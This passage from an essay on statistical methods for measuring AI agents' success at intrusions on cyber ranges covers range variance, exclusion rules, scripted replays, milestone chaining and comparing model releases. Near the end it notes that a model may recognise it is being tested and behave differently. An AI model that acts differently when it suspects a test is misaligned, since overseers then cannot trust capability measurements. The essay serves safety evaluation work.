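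Qiu proposes estimating the missing information from earlier tests. The public results of ten earlier systems predicted how much the repository grouping would widen the spread for a typical new system, to within 3 percent when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Evaluators could try this by running an inexpensive model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro once on many ranges. The model would have to succeed on some of them, since a model that always fails gives no information about how ranges differ. Qiu's correction worked only for single attempts, and the corrected intervals were still too narrow for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

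All these calculations treat the ranges as a random sample from the population. But designers build the ranges they find interesting and feasible, so even a wide interval may miss the rate on real company networks.

### Telemetry and exclusion rules

AI tests on virtual machines can suffer from the same host faults as SECURE's experiments, but the agent adds further things that can fail. For every run, an evaluator should log:

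- processor load, stolen cycles, memory and network errors on the host, and which other runs shared it
- the state of each machine in the range, including the defenders' software
- delays, errors and rate limits in the connection to the model
- commands that failed or ran out of time
- the versions of the model and scaffold, the tokens used, and the start and end times
- any traffic to addresses outside the range

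Extra memory or processors can make the task easier, so the evaluator should fix the limits on both as part of the target and use telemetry to check that those limits applied in each run.

Thorpe and colleagues chose their telemetry limits after seeing the results. With success rates, that would let an evaluator discard inconvenient runs, even unintentionally. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Before the first run, write down the faults that justify exclusion, such as a host restart or a connection failure lasting more than ten minutes.
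2. Have a script apply the list to the logs without access to the outcomes.
3. Resume an interrupted run from a saved state if possible, and otherwise repeat it.
4. Publish the number of excluded runs, and recalculate the rate with all of them counted as failures and then as successes.

Resuming an interrupted run is better than repeating it because long runs are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 5 hours, the other half fail after 20 hours, and each hour carries a 2 percent risk of interruption. If testers repeat interrupted runs until they have enough complete ones, the measured success rate will be 58 percent instead of 50. An exclusion rule that does not depend on outcomes will not prevent this bias, because a run's length is related to its outcome.

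GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs on Zero Energy, which gives an exact lower limit of 0.72 on its success rate. Counting the excluded run as a failure lowers that limit to 0.62.

Differences between days or host computers can remain even when no run breaks a limit. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes how defence testers handle a similar problem by including a separate effect for each day in their statistical models, which lets them generalise beyond the few days they observed. AI evaluators could do the same with dates and hosts if they spread each AI model's runs across several of both.

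### Checking the range with a scripted attack

SECURE's overload test would be very expensive to run with an AI agent, because an evaluator would need nearly 400 runs at each level of load to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60 to 50 percent. The evaluator can do most of the overload testing with a scripted attack instead. SECURE's fixed scan raised its alert at almost the same time in every run, so a few dozen repeats could reveal a delay that would go undetected in hundreds of AI runs.

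The commands from a successful AI run would make a suitable script. Evaluators could replay them on an empty host, on a crowded one and on another laboratory's copy of the range, and compare the time to each stage. The replay would also reveal accidental changes, such as a security update that blocks the attack route. It would not test parts of the range that the original run never used.

Equivalence margins work well for these timings. An evaluator might decide in advance that a difference of less than two seconds in reaching the first internal machine is harmless, then run enough replays to rule out a larger one. Ten attempts, however, are far too few to show that success rates are equivalent. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts on each of two testbeds, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −34 to +34 percentage points, so the matching results cannot establish equivalence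 within any smaller margin.

Full overlap between two intervals, which Luettgau and colleagues suggest supports equivalence, is too lenient a standard here. Two results of 3 in 10 give identical intervals even if the true rates are very different. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, instead calculate the probability that two systems are practically equivalent across several data sets. For intrusion tests, the evaluator would choose the margin and report the probability that the difference in success rates lies within it. With little data, that probability would rightly be low.

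### Input sweeps and inexpensive predictions

SECURE's rule of ten settings per uncertain input is rarely practical for AI tests, but a small factorial design can still be useful. Suppose an evaluator compares two values each of the token budget, scaffold, prompt and level of defence. Trying each of the 16 combinations once on each of five ranges takes 80 runs. Every comparison uses all 80 runs, with 40 on each side, and differences between the ranges cancel out. With the attempt variance from the invented example, the margin of error for each effect would be about 16 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a scaffold that raises the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, but too large to rank many small effects.

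SECURE's mathematical models carry over poorly because they described a fixed sequence of probes or a steady stream of packets, whereas an AI agent may abandon a scan after one reply and try a stolen password instead. Models of the defender's software remain useful. For example, an evaluator could replay traffic recorded from AI runs to Snort with different settings and count the alerts. The result would apply only if the alerts had no effect on the agent, since a blocked agent might have changed its approach.

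Multifidelity estimation would need a cheaper test whose results predict success in the full test. Candidates include a run with a smaller token budget, a run with an older model, or scores on narrow hacking tasks. The method removes at most 25 percent of the variance in the estimate if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.5, and at most 81 percent if the correlation is 0.9. A handful of ranges is too few to tell these cases apart, since an observed correlation of 0.9 across five ranges is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.99.

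The evaluator also needs the inexpensive result for many additional networks, and most of the saving disappears if each network requires a new range. The method would be more useful if the evaluator could predict the agent's performance on a network from a written description of it.

Prediction-powered inference, a related method introduced in 2023, is easier to use when the expensive part is checking the results and not running the attacks. Suppose an automated grader reads the transcripts of 200 runs and classifies 40 percent as genuine successes. People check a random 50 of them. In those 50, the grader found 42 percent successes and the people found 36 percent. The corrected estimate is

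0.40 + (0.36 − 0.42) = 0.34

This method is the multifidelity correction with a weight of 1. The human verdicts correspond to the emulation, and the grader corresponds to the mathematical model. An inaccurate grader likewise adds no bias, as long as the checked runs are a random sample and nobody used them to tune the grader. The method is well suited to finding runs that reached the goal through an unintended shortcut. It cannot reduce the sampling error of the 200 runs themselves or make up for having few ranges.

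### Milestones and chained steps

AI evaluators have tried their own version of SECURE's chain. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing a difficult task into milestones, starting the agent several times from each one, and multiplying the success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared this product with the success rate of complete runs. The comparison used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten tasks in programming, logic and mathematics, with 100 complete runs and 100 attempts at each milestone.

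When success required an agent to pass every milestone in order, the method worked well, and the true rate fell outside the 97.5 percent interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, as is usual in practice, the method underestimated success, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. This happened because agents found routes that skipped some milestones, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks that suited the method.

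The cause of the error is not specific to those models, which are now old. The router fault on Zero Energy also let agents skip a step. A chain that required that step would have underestimated the success rate, which is the more dangerous direction of error in a safety assessment.

A companion method, in which a human expert picks the best of several suggested actions at each step, was even less accurate. Its formula at least halves the estimated probability at every step, even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion. After ten steps, the estimate is at most about 1 in 1,000, however capable the model is.

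Later work asks what a record of complete failure at every milestone can prove. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the answer depends on what an attacker loses after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has k milestones, each with the same small success probability p, and the attacker can make B attempts, counting every try at a milestone. The approximate probability of finishing is

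- B × pᵏ if each failure sends the attacker back to the start
- (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the attacker keeps all progress

With four milestones, p = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the probability is about 1 in 10 billion if the attacker starts over, and 4 in a million if the attacker keeps all progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to a published test in which agents failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If every failure erases all progress, these results support 97.5 percent confidence that an attacker has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. A more detailed computer-assisted proof raises that limit to 185 attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress after a failure, the limit is only 10.

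In SECURE's chain, a detected attacker starts over completely, but a real attacker probably keeps some footholds. An intrusion test can measure this by recording which footholds survive a detection.

Their guarantee also requires that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in a real attack never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The milestone tests cannot check this. Suppose an attack has two steps, and an agent passes both on the 10 percent of networks that share a weakness but fails both on all other networks. Each step has a success rate of 10 percent, and multiplying the rates gives 1 percent, but the agent completes both steps on 10 percent of networks.

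Evaluators should therefore estimate the overall success rate from complete runs and use milestones to show where agents stop. If no complete run succeeds, they should not treat the product of the milestone rates as an upper limit on the risk.

### An attacker that adapts, changes and may recognise a test

SECURE had no method for an attacker that learns. Repeated runs can capture how an agent changes its choices within a run, but evaluators usually wipe its memory between runs, so they measure only first attempts. A real attacker could give the agent notes from earlier failures. To study learning across attempts, an evaluator would need to treat a whole series of attempts as one result and repeat the series from the beginning on several ranges.

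New releases cause a different problem, because a success rate measured for one model may not apply to its successor. Testing both on the same ranges makes the comparison much more precise. Miller gives the formula

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors for the two models and ρ is the correlation between their scores. If each model's standard error across five ranges is 0.17 and the correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give 0.23. Five ranges may therefore be enough to show that a new release is better, even if they say little about its success rate on other networks.

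This advantage disappears once both models solve every range. Reusing ranges also increases the risk that their details reach the training data. In July 2026, NIST started an evaluation program with test data that developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Intrusion tests could likewise keep some ranges private, and retire those that leak. The evaluator would need to run older models on the replacement ranges too, so that a change of ranges does not look like a change in ability.

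The bias from a model recognising that it is being tested does not shrink with more runs, and none of the intervals above account for it. Even comparing runs with different clues that the network is a test cannot show how a model would behave on a network it firmly believed was real. Without evidence about the size of this effect, the evaluator should list it as unmeasured instead of widening the interval by an arbitrary percentage.

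### A sample report line

For the five invented ranges, a report could read:

> Model X (version of 3 November, safeguards off, scaffold 2.1, up to 100 million tokens per run, starting on one office computer) reached the goal in 19 of 50 independent attempts, or 38 percent, with ten attempts on each of five ranges. No runs were excluded. Sampling error on these five ranges is plus or minus 10 percentage points (95 percent interval). The success rates on the individual ranges were 0, 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent. If the ranges are a fair sample of small company networks, the 95 percent interval for the average success rate on such networks is 0 to 84 percent. Neither interval includes realism error, which was not measured. The ranges had no staff or responding defenders, and the model may have recognised them as tests, so the success rate on real networks could be higher or lower.
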